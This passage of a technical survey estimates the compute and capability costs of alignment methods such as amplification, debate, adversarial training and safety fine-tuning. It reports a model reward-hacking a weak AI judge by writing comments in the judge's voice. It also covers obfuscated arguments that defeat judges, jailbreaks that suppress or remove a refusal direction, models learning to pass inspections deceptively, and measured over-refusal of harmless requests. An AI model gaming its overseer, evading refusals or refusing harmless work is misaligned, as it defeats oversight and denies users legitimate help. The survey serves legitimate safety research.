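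Verification would replace the search with a mathematical proof that no input leads to a catastrophic output. It requires a proof method that works for very large networks and an exact specification of "catastrophic", which people can't write down. Christiano suggested using a slow, trusted model of the overseer as the specification. The finished system wouldn't have to run this model, so its slowness would matter only during verification. A critic expected that a proof would require running the overseer model far more often than training does, and that the ratio would increase in more complex environments. Christiano thought the extra compute might be small if the safety property is easy to satisfy and most of the network's capacity goes into the task itself.

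Transparency would let developers examine a network's internal workings to learn when it would misbehave. Christiano was hopeful about this for deliberate misbehaviour, as opposed to incompetence. Training makes a part of the network capable only if that part is active on the training data, so competent sabotage must rely on parts that are already active there. Developers could look for those parts using inputs they already have, without having to imagine the input that would trigger the sabotage. But they would need to understand a network that may be more capable than they are. Repeatedly training away the bad intentions they can see may also select for ones they can't. Christiano thought developers with any doubts about their tools should treat finding even one bad intention as a near miss and rethink the whole project.

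## The cost of a stronger overseer

The methods so far rely on an overseer who can tell a good decision from a bad one, but no unaided person can do this for some kinds of work. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) gives the examples of setting economic policy and managing the security of a large computer network. One person can't do these jobs or take in enough information to judge how well a machine did them. Developers could eventually judge an economic policy by how the economy grows, but a system that gets feedback only every few years learns very slowly. If they instead reward something easier to measure, such as user satisfaction, a capable system may learn to fake it.

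One way to strengthen the overseer is to give it AI assistants. They increase the compute needed for each label but need not increase the compute needed to run the finished system, as in Christiano's plan to evaluate only a sample of decisions.

### Amplification as a calculation

In the ideal version of Christiano's iterated amplification, a person splits a hard question into easier ones and passes each to another person, who splits it again. With 5 subquestions per split and 6 levels below the original question, the tree has 1 + 5 + 25 + 125 + 625 + 3,125 + 15,625 = 19,531 nodes, each worked on by a person. Answering ten thousand questions this way would take about 195 million pieces of human work.

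Training replaces most of the tree. People first answer the simplest questions alone, and a model learns to imitate them. They then answer slightly harder questions with the help of about 5 calls to that model, and the model learns to give their final answers directly. After six of these assisted rounds, the model can answer the question at the top of the tree in one call. With 10,000 labels per round, training takes 70,000 human labels and 300,000 model calls. A seventh level would make the tree five times as large but add only 10,000 human labels and 50,000 model calls to the training.

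Christiano and colleagues ran the rounds as one continuous process with four parts:

1. An expert splits some questions, gets subanswers from the current model and combines them.
2. A second model learns to predict what the expert does.
3. The second model takes the expert's place and answers many more questions in the same way.
4. The main model learns to produce those answers directly.

They tested this on five toy problems, such as finding the distance between two points in a network of 64 points, with a fixed program as the expert. Amplification needed modestly more training steps than learning from the right answers and about twice as much computation per question, so the total was somewhat more than double. It needed tens of thousands of examples from the expert, while learning directly from right answers took tens of millions. The saving in expert work is large because splitting a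 question is much easier than answering it. But a program did the splitting, so the experiment doesn't show that people can split real problems this way. The extra computation also grows in proportion to the amount of training, since every training question needs a newly generated answer.

### What imperfect imitation loses

A trained model only approximates the tree, and its mistakes enter the labels for the next round. Suppose that an answer is right only if all five subanswers are right, and that imitation adds an independent error with probability 0.0001 at each node. The top answer is then right with probability 0.9999^19,531, or about 14%. For it to be right 99% of the time, the error rate per node would have to be about one in two million, which is about 200 times lower. Reaching that rate takes about 200 times as many labels if the overseer is perfectly consistent, and about 40,000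 times as many if the labels are noisy, according to the formulas in the earlier section.

The result is very different if the top answer can still be right when a subanswer is wrong. If the top answer depends on the majority of five subanswers, an error of 1% at every node leaves an error of only about 1% at the top, provided the mistakes are independent. They may not be, because the same model gives all five subanswers. The extra compute and data that amplification requires therefore depend on how the questions divide, which developers may not know in advance.

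The trained model may also reach its answers quite differently from the tree. Christiano and colleagues consider this an advantage, since solving a problem as a whole is often more efficient than solving it in pieces. But approving every step in the tree does not check the model's own reasoning.

### A budget for judging

Suppose judging an episode takes 200 times as much compute as the episode itself. If the overseer judges a fraction p of episodes, training costs 1 + 200p times as much as before:

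| Share of episodes judged | Training cost | Labels from 100 million episodes |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 11 times | 5 million |
| 0.5% | 2 times | 500,000 |
| 0.05% | 1.1 times | 50,000 |

These factors apply to the stage where the judging happens, so their effect on the whole project depends on that stage's share of the total.

With an overhead of 10%, the 347,000 labels from the earlier example would require a run of about 700 million episodes, and a run of 10 million would provide only 5,000. The correction scheme for sparse judgements can supplement these labels with a signal that takes few resources to produce on the other episodes, but the signal has to be good. Human time may run out before compute does. If each judgement takes a person three hours, 50,000 labels take 150,000 hours, or more than 80 years of full-time work.

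### A slow overseer for a fast system

Christiano's argument that an aligned system a tenth as efficient as its rival could oversee a faster one comes from an essay on Arbital, an online collection of writing about alignment. A developer who put the slow system on the market would need ten times the rival's compute for every decision. Using it as an overseer adds far less. If it scores one decision in a hundred during training, and a score takes as much compute as ten fast decisions, training takes 10% more compute and the fast system then runs on its normal amount. Even if every score took 20 queries to the slow system, it would use as much compute as 200 fast decisions, as in the budget above, and scoring one decision in 2,000 would again add 10%.

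This works if the slow system needs a lot of compute to run, but it works less well if the system needs a lot of compute to train. If the aligned method needs ten times as much training compute to reach the same ability, the developer must use ten times as much as the rival before any judging begins. If the developer instead trains the overseer with the same amount of compute as the rival, the overseer will be about as able as an unaligned system trained on a tenth of that compute. The developer's total compute use is then at least double the rival's, and the overseer is weaker than the system it has to judge. The developer must hope that longer deliberation makes up for the difference.

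Christiano's argument also requires that, for every action, the system's expectation of the overseer's score, given all its information, equals its expectation of the action's real value to us. The overseer's judgement must therefore capture whatever the trained system can tell about what we value. The overseer can still make errors that the system can't predict, because these don't change which action has the highest expected score. But if the system can predict that one plan will score 0.8 and is really worth 0.3, while another will score 0.6 and is worth 0.6, training on the scores teaches it to choose the first.

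Christiano thought the condition was plausible because the overseer can spend much longer on a decision than the system did and has the help of assistants as capable as the system. He did not claim to have shown that the condition holds.

### Cases where the condition fails

A model can learn to exploit an overseer that is too weak, as an experiment at Google DeepMind shows. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition mathematics. A smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged the solutions without access to the right answers. The trained model's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. It had learned to sound authoritative, declare problems flawed and insert comments in the voice of the judge. By the time training was 30% complete, about 90% of its solutions contained such comments.

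The judge in this experiment needed fewer resources than Christiano's overseer in every respect, so the result doesn't refute his argument. But it shows how quickly a system can find the difference between A and V. A developer without the right answers would have had trouble noticing this, since the reward looked good throughout.

More compute for the overseer doesn't always help. Suppose an AI system claims that a huge number is prime, and supports the claim by splitting the possible factors into ranges and asserting that no range contains a factor. A quick test can show that the number is composite without revealing a factor. An opponent may therefore know that one of the assertions is false but be unable to say which, because finding a factor could take impractically long. A judge who looks for a specific faulty step won't find it. Researchers call this an obfuscated argument, and it has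 appeared in debates between people as well as in theory.

### What debate costs in theory

In AI safety via debate, two AI systems argue before a human judge, who rewards the winner. The hope is that an opponent will point to the one step that matters, so the judge needn't examine the rest. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) works out the resources this requires when the debaters have limited computing power.

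One debater, Alice, carries out a procedure of J steps and writes down each one. For example, the procedure could be a review of research on whether caffeine helps students learn, with one step being to exclude studies with clear methodological flaws. The other debater, Bob, checks the steps and may object to one, and the judge examines only that step. If human judgements are consistent, each debater's work is of order J log J, and the number of human judgements doesn't depend on J. An honest debater wins even against an opponent with unlimited computing power.

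Human judgements usually vary, so in a second version Alice states how likely people are to agree with each judgement, and raters check the disputed probability. The number of ratings then depends on a sensitivity λ, defined so that if no judgement's probability changes by more than one percentage point, the probability of the final answer changes by less than λ points. The debaters' work grows to order λ²J log J, and the number of ratings to order λ². For a fixed λ, the number of ratings still doesn't depend on J, but λ can be as large as J, and the saving disappears once λ reaches about √J.

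The constants are also large, so "a constant number" of ratings can still mean millions. The constants in the published protocol give about 20 million ratings for one disputed step, even when λ is 1. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use different constants in a computer-checked version of the proof, and nobody would run the protocol literally.

Both versions assume that a patient enough person could check the entire written argument, and that the debaters can predict human judgements very accurately. Debate also uses extra compute after training, because Brown-Cohen and colleagues intend it to continue, without the human, when the system is in use. Users trust Alice's answer only if Bob finds no fault. If Bob needs about as much compute to check an answer as Alice needs to produce it, each answer takes about twice as much compute as it would without Bob. Developers can leave Bob out, but the theorem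 then doesn't cover the answers.

A later paper, *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026), showed that for a computation made of a billion elementary logical operations, the judge needs to inspect at most 33 bits of the debate and its input. The theorem assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power, so it doesn't limit how much compute they need.

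### Debate when nobody can find the flaw

Writing out the full argument is expensive, and debates in which Alice only expands the disputed parts are vulnerable to obfuscation. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, proposed a protocol that needs neither the full argument nor the exact location of the flaw:

1. Alice, the prover, answers the question and splits it into b subclaims.
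2. Bob, the estimator, says how probable the subclaims are.
3. Alice picks a subclaim whose probability she considers wrong, and says whether it is too high or too low.
4. They repeat this on the chosen subclaim for ℓ levels. At the bottom, one human judgement settles whether Bob's last estimate was wrong in the direction Alice said.

If Alice has hidden one false subclaim among many and can't find it herself, Bob can give each subclaim a small probability of being false. Alice then can't show that any particular estimate is badly wrong, so she earns little.

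The guarantee for a truthful Alice depends on a stability factor, κ. If each subanswer has at most a small probability e of being wrong, the answer built from them must be wrong with probability at most κe. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two thirds of studies support. The conclusion that most studies support it has a κ of 4. Alice must also know the answers to all the subclaims in her argument. The July 2026 version of the paper corrects an error in the main theorem's definition of stability.

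Under these conditions, training gets a useful signal after about κ^ℓ debates. For the tree with 5 branches and 6 levels, that is 64 debates if κ is 2 and 4,096 if κ is 4. If Bob picked subclaims at random until he found the flaw, training would need about 15,625 debates. Each debate needs one human judgement, so reducing the number of debates can save considerable human work.

Bob's computation is another matter. The bound on the cost of one debate is of order

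b × 2^(3b) × n × ℓ³ / η² calls to Alice,

where n is the length of the question and η is the advantage that Alice may still gain by lying. For answers that are right at least 95% of the time, η has to be about 0.01/κ^(ℓ+1). With b = 5, ℓ = 6 and κ = 2, this comes to about 6 × 10¹⁵ calls even if n is left out, compared with 19,531 nodes in the whole tree. A trained network might do Bob's job for far less, since the bound describes one construction that suffices. But at this size the theorem offers no saving in compute. Each further level multiplies the bound by a little over κ² and the tree by b, so the protocol becomes cheaper only for deep arguments in which κ is well below √b.

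When the argument is unstable, Alice loses even if she is right. Brown-Cohen and colleagues chose this deliberately, because the protocol can't distinguish true claims from false ones in such cases. Rejecting a true claim is safer than accepting a false one, but it makes the aligned system less useful. If a developer's problems have no stable decomposition, the system performs worse on them, and no amount of extra training would recover the lost performance.

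Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, object that debate requires two equally able systems and an incentive for one of them to be truthful, so they designed protocols in which a single system convinces a verifier. If a conclusion still holds when a fraction ε of the human judgements behind it are wrong, one of these protocols needs only on the order of 1/ε judgements, or about 100 when ε is 1%. This protocol assumes that the system lacks the computing power to break certain cryptographic tools. They also cite a proof that no such protocol can work efficiently for every computation, because the verifier has to check every judgement if the conclusion depends on each one being right. Amplification, both kinds of debate and this alternative are therefore all most efficient on problems whose answers don't depend on any single judgement.

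### What experimenters have spent

Kenton and colleagues also trained their model by debate, with one copy proposing a solution and another criticising it before the same weak judge. This largely stopped the gaming. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% for training with the judge alone and 77.3% for training on the right answers. The gain over the judge alone is small, but accuracy also stayed near its peak as training continued. That stability matters more than the gain when nobody can measure accuracy.

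Debate took more training steps. Kenton and colleagues cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep the two players stable, and only about half of each batch trained the model to solve problems. If progress slowed in proportion to both, debate would need eight times as many steps, though the slowdown is seldom exactly proportional. Separate networks for the two players would have doubled the memory needed. The judge read every solution eight times with or without debate, so these readings add compute compared with checking the answers automatically, but not compared with using an AI judge without debate.

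This is nearly the reverse of Christiano's plan, since an overseer that uses little compute judges every episode, instead of one that uses a lot judging a few. If each reading took a fortieth of an episode's compute, eight readings would add 20%, however long the run. Kenton and colleagues found that more work by the debaters could partly make up for a weaker judge. When they stopped the judge from reasoning at length, adding a third turn, in which the first player answers the criticism, raised accuracy almost to that of the ordinary judge with two turns.

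The criticism needs oversight too. In early trials without a word limit, the critic learned to win by writing at great length, whether or not the solution was right. A limit of up to 150 words solved this, but it also prevented the critic from explaining subtle errors. Kenton and colleagues think that players in debate training will learn to game the judge unless developers restrict them, so the research needed to find suitable restrictions is part of the overhead.

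A stronger critic helps only if the judge can use its criticism. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested five pairs of models on programming and logic problems, without training them. Debate improved the judge's verdicts in three pairs and made no difference in the other two. It helped where the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. A single criticism gave most of the benefit, and further rounds added no measurable improvement. Developers could therefore use a little compute to test a pair before committing more to debate in training. However, five pairs are few to base a rule on, and rebuttals may be more useful during training, as they were for Kenton and colleagues' weakened judge.

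Oversight can also lengthen training while the chips do little, a delay that a count of calculations would miss. *SeekJudge* (2026) describes an AI judge for agents that operate a computer, and measures how long each round of training takes. Apart from the running time of the agent and the computer, most of the overhead was time spent waiting for the judge's verdicts. Its developers also tested a version that starts judging before an episode has finished.

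### Hubinger's verdicts and what has changed

When Hubinger assessed amplification by imitation in 2020, before any of these experiments, he mainly doubted whether models would pass the repeated inspections. Building the inspection into training could require much more oversight in total, but would train the model to pass. He thought this would take fewer resources overall only if it made success considerably more likely, and warned that a model might learn to pass without being safe. Training on the overseer's approval could be more efficient than imitation, because evaluating an answer is usually easier than producing one, but it might reward models for hiding how they won approval.

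Hubinger noted that self-play, which debate uses, had worked well in Go and StarCraft, suggesting it was an efficient way to train. But debate also needs a human judge, who would greatly limit the amount of data. He suggested training a model to predict the judge's decisions, and expected this to raise safety problems of its own.

AI judges have since removed that limit on data, and the experiments with them support his warning. Developers such as Cursor now spend more compute on post-training than on pretraining, so the unaligned benchmark already includes much of the compute for reinforcement learning, which might still have counted as overhead in 2020. The overhead of debate is mainly the critic, the slower learning and any compute the judge needs beyond that of an automatic check.

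The newer experiments give no similar reason to revise his view of inspections, because Kenton and colleagues' judge saw only the visible solutions, not the model's private reasoning or internal workings. The experiments cover only the resources needed to judge answers, and a developer who also wants to inspect the model that produced them would need more.

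## Overheads measured on language models

Most experiments on the overhead of alignment test simpler methods than debate or amplification, usually training a model to refuse harmful requests or to prefer the more cooperative of two actions. Some papers report the extra computation a method needs, while others report lost capability, which researchers call an alignment tax or safety tax. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (Sun, Zhang et al., 2026) defines this tax as a model's score on general tests before safety training minus its score afterwards.

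Measuring overhead means comparing two methods at equal performance, so any lost capability has to be counted as the compute needed to recover it. In *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, Canale (2026) proposes this conversion as one way to measure the alignment tax, with the level of safety held fixed.

### Turning lost capability into compute

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many training runs, that predicts a language model's loss (how badly it predicts text) from the compute used to train it. In 2020 researchers at OpenAI estimated that loss falls roughly as compute to the power −0.05. If an aligned method raises the loss by 1%, the developer has to multiply compute by 1.01^(1/0.05) = 1.01^20 = 1.22 to get back to the benchmark's loss, an overhead of 22%. Under the same law, if the developer tolerates 10% more compute, the method can raise the loss by only about 0.5%, and if the developer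 tolerates twice the compute, by 3.5%.

These figures depend on the shape of the curve. Text is partly unpredictable, so no amount of compute reduces the loss to zero. Suppose a model has a loss of 2.0, of which 1.7 is unavoidable, and the remaining 0.3 falls as compute to the power −0.15. A 1% rise in the total loss would be a 6.7% rise in the reducible part, and recovering it would take about 54% more compute. To convert a rise in loss into extra compute reliably, a developer has to fit the curve to their own models.

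The loss also says little about a model after post-training, which deliberately makes it write less like the average web page. Researchers therefore report scores on tests of mathematics, knowledge or instruction following, and these convert less cleanly. A score can't fall much below chance or rise above 100%, and the same compute adds many points on one test and hardly any on another. With two invented slopes, the conversion looks like this:

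| Drop in score | Overhead if tenfold compute adds 10 points | Overhead if it adds 20 points |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 points | 10% | 5% |
| 2 points | 58% | 26% |
| 4 points | 151% | 58% |
| 7 points | 401% | 124% |

A drop that looks negligible in a paper may therefore correspond to an overhead above the 10% that Christiano thought tolerable, and many experiments are too small to detect a difference of 0.4 points. Better data may recover the lost points with almost no extra compute, in which case the table overstates the overhead. The table may also understate it, if the safety training damages whatever the model would have learned from the extra compute.

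### The early evidence

The idea of a tax is older than language models. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) traces it to image classifiers, which lost accuracy when researchers trained them to resist manipulated images.

The best-known early figures for language models come from InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained with human feedback in 2022. OpenAI reported that pretraining GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days. A petaflop/s-day is the work a machine does in a day at a million billion calculations per second. Post-training InstructGPT took about 65 petaflop/s-days, or 1.8% as much. Post-training lowered the model's scores on some public language tests, but, as Canale recounts, OpenAI greatly reduced these losses by mixing in further pretraining updates.

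Anthropic's experiments in the same year were even more encouraging. Training with human feedback lowered the test scores of models below about 10 billion parameters but raised those of models with 13 and 52 billion. This "alignment bonus" is partly due to the baseline, a model trained only to continue text. Anthropic gave the tests without worked examples, and without them such a model often continues the text instead of answering the question. Human feedback teaches it to answer, which any developer would want to do anyway.

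Since then, reinforcement learning has grown mostly to train skills like coding. If safety training remains a short separate stage, its share of training compute may now be even smaller than InstructGPT's 1.8%. But an aligned method that changes how reinforcement learning works, as debate does, affects a stage that may now use half of all training compute.

### Changing what a model reads in pretraining

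In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested the hypothesis that models learn to misbehave partly from stories and articles about misbehaving AI. They trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on about 550 billion tokens each. One model's training data included roughly 1% synthetic documents in which AI systems face high-stakes choices and act well. They then gave the models thousands of scenarios, each with two possible actions, one of which was misaligned but useful for gaining power or avoiding shutdown.

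The ordinary model chose the misaligned action 45% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained with the added documents. On questions from sources for which Tice and colleagues had written no documents, the rate fell from 40% to 6%. The difference remained after both models went through the same post-training. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model still chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the other model.

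Each run took about 20,000 hours on an H100, a high-end AI chip, so the extra tokens added about 200 hours. Writing the documents may take more compute than training on them. If a model with 32 billion parameters wrote all 5.5 billion tokens, the writing would take about 1.5% as much compute as the training run, by the usual rules of thumb (two calculations per parameter for each token written, six for each token in training). Tice and colleagues used several models, some smaller than this.

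These overheads are small, but the model also lost capability. After post-training, it averaged 0.45 on seven tests, compared with 0.49 for the ordinary model. Most of the loss came from two tests of everyday science and physical common sense, where its scores fell by 11 points each. If tenfold compute added 10 points, recovering the average loss of 4 points would take 151% more compute, far above the 1% overhead from the extra tokens. Tice and colleagues consider the loss minor and expect small changes to remove it. They point out that the makers of the ordinary data had tuned it on several of these tests, so almost any addition might lower the scores. They did only one training run for each mixture, so they could not tell how much of the difference was due to chance.

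Tice and colleagues also tried adding the documents late, by training the finished base model on a billion further tokens, half of them synthetic. This took fewer resources than including the documents throughout, and increased the amount of training by less than 0.2%. After post-training, the model chose the misaligned action in 15.2% of cases, compared with 13.2% when the documents had been present throughout, and its average score was 0.47. If a billion tokens were enough for a model of any size, the overhead would be additive, and would be 0.003% for a model trained on 30 trillion tokens. If synthetic documents must make up 1% of a larger model's data, the overhead is multiplicative, and the same model would need 300 billion synthetic tokens. Tice and colleagues leave open which is right.

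They also tried removing text about AI instead of adding to it. Their filter flagged 9.3% of the pretraining data, which they replaced with repeats of other documents, so training took the same compute. The rate of misaligned choices fell to 31% and the average score to 0.48. Filtering mainly reduces the supply of training data, which matters little to a developer with text to spare but means that one who already trains on everything available has to repeat more of it.

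### Protecting capabilities during safety training

In safety training, the adjustments to a model's weights can overwrite what it already knew. The standard remedy is to mix in general data, which makes training longer. Sun and colleagues try to avoid the damage by changing the direction of each adjustment:

1. On small samples of general data, for example about helpfulness and truthfulness, calculate which changes to the weights would affect performance most. These are the reference directions.
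2. Calculate the change that the safety examples call for.
3. Remove the part of that change that lies along the reference directions, and apply the rest.
4. Recalculate the reference directions every few steps, because they shift as the model changes.

In a model with only two weights, if the safety examples call for a change of (3, 4) and the reference direction is (1, 0), the method applies (0, 4). The method protects the chosen capabilities only approximately, and only for small steps. It doesn't protect capabilities that the samples don't represent.

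Plain safety training took 1 hour 49 minutes, the new method 2 hours 56 minutes, and mixing in general data 4 hours 5 minutes. For Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, plain training lowered the instruction-following score from 64.3 to 57.3, while the new method kept it at 63.0. Its score on a test of resistance to misleading changes in wording fell from 77.6 to 69.5 with plain training and to 69.7 with the new method. With the new method, Llama 3.1 8B still lost 7 points on instruction following, and both models did slightly worse than with plain training on a test of refusing harmful requests.

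The new method takes 1.6 times as long as plain safety training. If the unaligned benchmark includes no safety training, the overhead is the full 2 hours 56 minutes plus any training needed to recover the lost points. Most of the ratios below have the same limitation, because researchers usually compare one safety method with another rather than with no safety training.

### Training against attacks

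Safety training often fails against jailbreaks, which are requests written to get around a model's refusals. Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, attribute this to a single point of failure. A model represents each token as a long list of numbers, and refusal depends largely on one pattern in these numbers, called the refusal direction, which jailbreaks tend to suppress. Adding the pattern makes the model refuse harmless requests, and deleting it makes the model comply with harmful ones.

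Coalson and Hong find this direction, block it, and train the model to refuse without it. They then look for the new direction the model now relies on, block both, and repeat the process up to ten times. Six kinds of jailbreak succeeded 1.6% of the time on average across five models with 2 to 14 billion parameters. Each weight update takes about two forward and two backward passes, compared with one of each for plain fine-tuning.

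Two forms of adversarial training, CAT and LAT, take 11 runs per update. They first search for a change to the model's internal numbers that produces harmful behaviour, and then train the model to resist it. The new method therefore uses about 5.5 times less compute per update than adversarial training, but twice as much as plain fine-tuning. LAT was nearly as robust as the new method. Attacks on it succeeded 2.1% of the time, and the difference was not statistically significant. The count of runs per update also does not include how many updates each method needs.

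Average general accuracy hardly changed, falling from 63.4% to 62.9%, but the models became more reluctant to help. The share of harmless but harmful-sounding requests they answered fell from 92% to 80% on average, and from 72% to 46% for Llama 2. An attack success rate of 1.6% also does not rule out catastrophic failures. Even 200 prompts without a single failure would only have excluded failure rates above 1.5%, by the 3/r rule.

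Many developers let customers train a model further on their own data, and a few harmful examples can undo its safety training. Other defences protect against this. In *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?*, Akram, Yenugu and colleagues (2026) combined two existing ones. At each step of safety training, they disturb the model's internal activations in the most damaging direction and simulate the weight change that a harmful example would cause. They then train the model to stay safe under the disturbance and to reduce the effect of such weight changes. Each step takes about four forward and four backward passes instead of one of each, but the developer does this extra computation only once, and neither later training nor use becomes slower. The evidence of a benefit is thin, since they tested each version on ten prompts after a single training run.

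The opposite approach is to change the customer's training. In *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2026) studied models that start to misbehave on unrelated topics after being trained on one narrow kind of bad advice. They mixed ordinary, well-behaved examples into the customer's data. The most effective examples were those that an aligned model predicts much better than a misaligned one does. Adding 5% of such data reduced the broad misbehaviour of Qwen2.5-7B by 94%. Choosing the examples added at most about another 1% to the compute when spread over many customers' runs.

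They also tested a penalty for departing from the original model's behaviour. It needs almost no extra compute, but it can stop the model from learning. When they redefined arithmetic symbols, such as making a plus sign mean multiplication, ordinary training reached 30% to 38% accuracy, while training with the penalty reached at most 1%. Measured by compute alone, the penalty has one of the lowest overheads, but on such a task it may not reach the benchmark with any amount of compute. On questions in Faroese, however, the penalty improved the results slightly.

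The next table applies the stage formula from the first section to these methods, assuming that the whole stage grows by the factor shown.

| Method | Growth of the stage | Added to total if the stage was 1% of it | If it was half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of selected data (Kaczér and colleagues) | 1.05 times the data | 0.05% | 2.5% |
| Protected directions (Sun and colleagues) | 1.6 times the time | 0.6% | 31% |
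| Repeated blocking of refusal (Coalson and Hong) | 2 times the runs per update | 1% | 50% |
| Mixing in general data (Sun and colleagues) | 2.2 times the time | 1.2% | 62% |
| Double disturbance (Akram and colleagues) | 4 times the runs per update | 3% | 150% |
| CAT and LAT | 11 times the runs per update | 10% | 500% |

As long as safety training remains a short final stage, even adversarial training keeps overhead within a 10% tolerance. The main overhead is then likely to be the lost capability.

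### When safety training damages reasoning

The largest reported losses come from reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before they answer. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Tax*, started with s1.1-32B, a reasoning model built on an ordinary Qwen model, and trained it on 1,000 harmful questions paired with safe answers. In one version of the data, every answer was a short, fixed thought followed by a flat refusal. The other version, SafeChain, used answers with long chains of thought written by DeepSeek-R1-70B.

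| Model | Average reasoning accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model, before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| Reasoning model | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| After SafeChain | 56.3% | 30.8% |
| After flat refusals | 32.5% | 0.8% |

Safety training on flat refusals took only ten minutes on eight chips, but it erased more than the model had gained from reasoning training, a loss of 31 points. Switching the data to SafeChain raised the training time to 15 minutes and reduced the loss to 7 points. The amount of computation is therefore a very poor measure of the overhead here.

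But SafeChain also left the model far less safe, so this isn't a comparison at equal safety. The most favourable result has the same problem. DeepSeek-32B, a reasoning model from the same family as the model that wrote the SafeChain answers, lost only 1 point on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, but its share of harmful answers fell only from 50.7% to 42.1%. A third model, LIMO-32B, lost 8 points on GPQA and became no safer.

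Huang and colleagues guessed that safety data does less damage when it resembles what the model would write itself. Later work supports this. *ThinkSafe* (2026) steers a model towards refusal, has it write its own safety examples and trains it on them, with favourable results for Qwen3 and DeepSeek models. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) brings existing safety data closer to the model's own style. It also cites a study in which shorter chains of thought gave a better trade-off, so brevity was probably not the only problem with the flat refusals. Coalson and Hong saw a similar effect in ordinary models, where using another model's answers made their method less robust and the model more likely to refuse harmless requests. Kaczér and colleagues found that adding more randomly chosen well-behaved examples made the model less coherent,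 but adding more examples in the model's own words did not.

The measured tax also depends on the baseline. After training on SafeChain, s1.1-32B was 7 points worse than before but 15 points better than the ordinary model it came from. *SAVeR²* (2026) defines the tax relative to the model just before safety training and counts it as zero if accuracy doesn't fall, so a method that includes further practice in reasoning can show no tax even if safety training holds the model back. A competitor could give an unaligned model the same practice and end up ahead. To assess competitiveness, the aligned model has to be compared with the best model that the same resources could have produced without the safety objective.

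Huang and colleagues called the trade-off apparently unavoidable for developers who train reasoning first and safety second. The later results make that doubtful. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, concludes that the size of the loss depends on how researchers train and test models, and that they should measure safety and usefulness together instead of assuming a loss. This seems right, although a loss that better data could avoid still counts as overhead until someone finds that data.

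### Losses that ordinary tests miss

General tests rarely include requests that sound dangerous, so they can't show how safety training affects a model's answers to such requests. Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026), in *Who Pays More for Safety?*, measured this effect in four open models with 27 to 72 billion parameters. They removed each model's refusal direction to obtain an unaligned version. Then they gave both versions harmless but alarming-sounding requests in English, Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean and Thai, and an AI judge chose the more helpful answer. They measured the loss of helpfulness in each language as the share of comparisons that the unaligned version won.

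For most of the models, this overhead was higher in most other languages than in English. It was often higher even in Chinese, where safety training had improved the models' safety about as much as in English. Outright refusals explained only part of the difference. When both versions answered, the aligned one tended to give less practical detail and cover less of the topic.

Qwen3 was the exception, since safety training reduced its performance most in English. The training had little effect on safety in the other languages, so performance fell less there. To check that removing the refusal direction had not distorted this result, Yoon and colleagues trained two versions of a smaller Qwen3 model that differed only in whether 20,000 training examples were English safety data. The version without the safety data won 57.9% of the comparisons in English and an average of 41.6% in the other languages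 they could test.

On ordinary multilingual tests, the gap between the aligned and unaligned versions of the four large models varied little across languages. A researcher who used only those tests would have missed the disparity. There is also no obvious way to express this kind of loss as an amount of extra compute, because a more capable model can be just as reluctant to give a full answer. The loss still matters for competitiveness, since users who get evasive answers may switch to a rival.

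### Larger models and harder targets

Almost all these experiments used models with fewer than 100 billion parameters, which are far behind the systems that leading companies train. Canale proposes setting a target for each risk, such as an attack success rate below 10%, and measuring how the effort needed to reach it grows with the number of parameters, P. If effort and the developer's compute budget both grow as powers of P, the overhead is sublinear when effort has the smaller exponent and multiplicative when the exponents are equal.

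Canale reanalysed published data on the adversarial training of Pythia models used as classifiers. The compute needed to reach the 10% target grew with model size P as P^0.60, with a 95% interval of 0.42 to 0.78 for the exponent. A model ten times larger therefore needed about four times as much adversarial training. If its pretraining took ten times as much compute, its overhead was about 40% of the smaller model's. This is some of the most direct evidence for sublinear overhead, though it covers only one kind of attack on classifiers.

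In a second study, Canale trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters to correct particular faults. The compute needed to correct false answers hardly changed with the parameter count P (exponent −0.05), while the compute needed to correct stated intentions to take risky actions grew as P^0.48. For sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user, the estimated exponent was 0.89, too uncertain to distinguish from 1. Developers usually train larger models on more data as well, so total training compute grows faster than P. Even with an exponent of 1, correcting the fault would then take a smaller share of training compute as models grow.

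However, the exponents may rise with model size. For the two faults with clear results, effort grew faster among the larger models than among the smaller ones, nearly in proportion to P. Canale proved that the exponent must rise when the total effort is a sum of several power laws, because the fastest-growing term eventually dominates. Suppose one fault takes 100 × P^0.5 units to correct and another takes P^1.2, with P measured in multiples of the smallest model. Near the smallest size, the total grows with an exponent of 0.51, so the second fault would be hard to notice in experiments on small models alone. The exponent is 0.89 for a model a thousand times larger and 1.2 for one a million times larger.

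Results from Kaczér and colleagues also suggest that the overhead grew with model size. With 5% of selected data, broad misbehaviour in the 7-billion-parameter model fell to an average of 1.0% of answers. In the 32-billion-parameter model, the same share of data left 4.5%, and reducing it to 0.8% took 20%. These are single runs at only two sizes.

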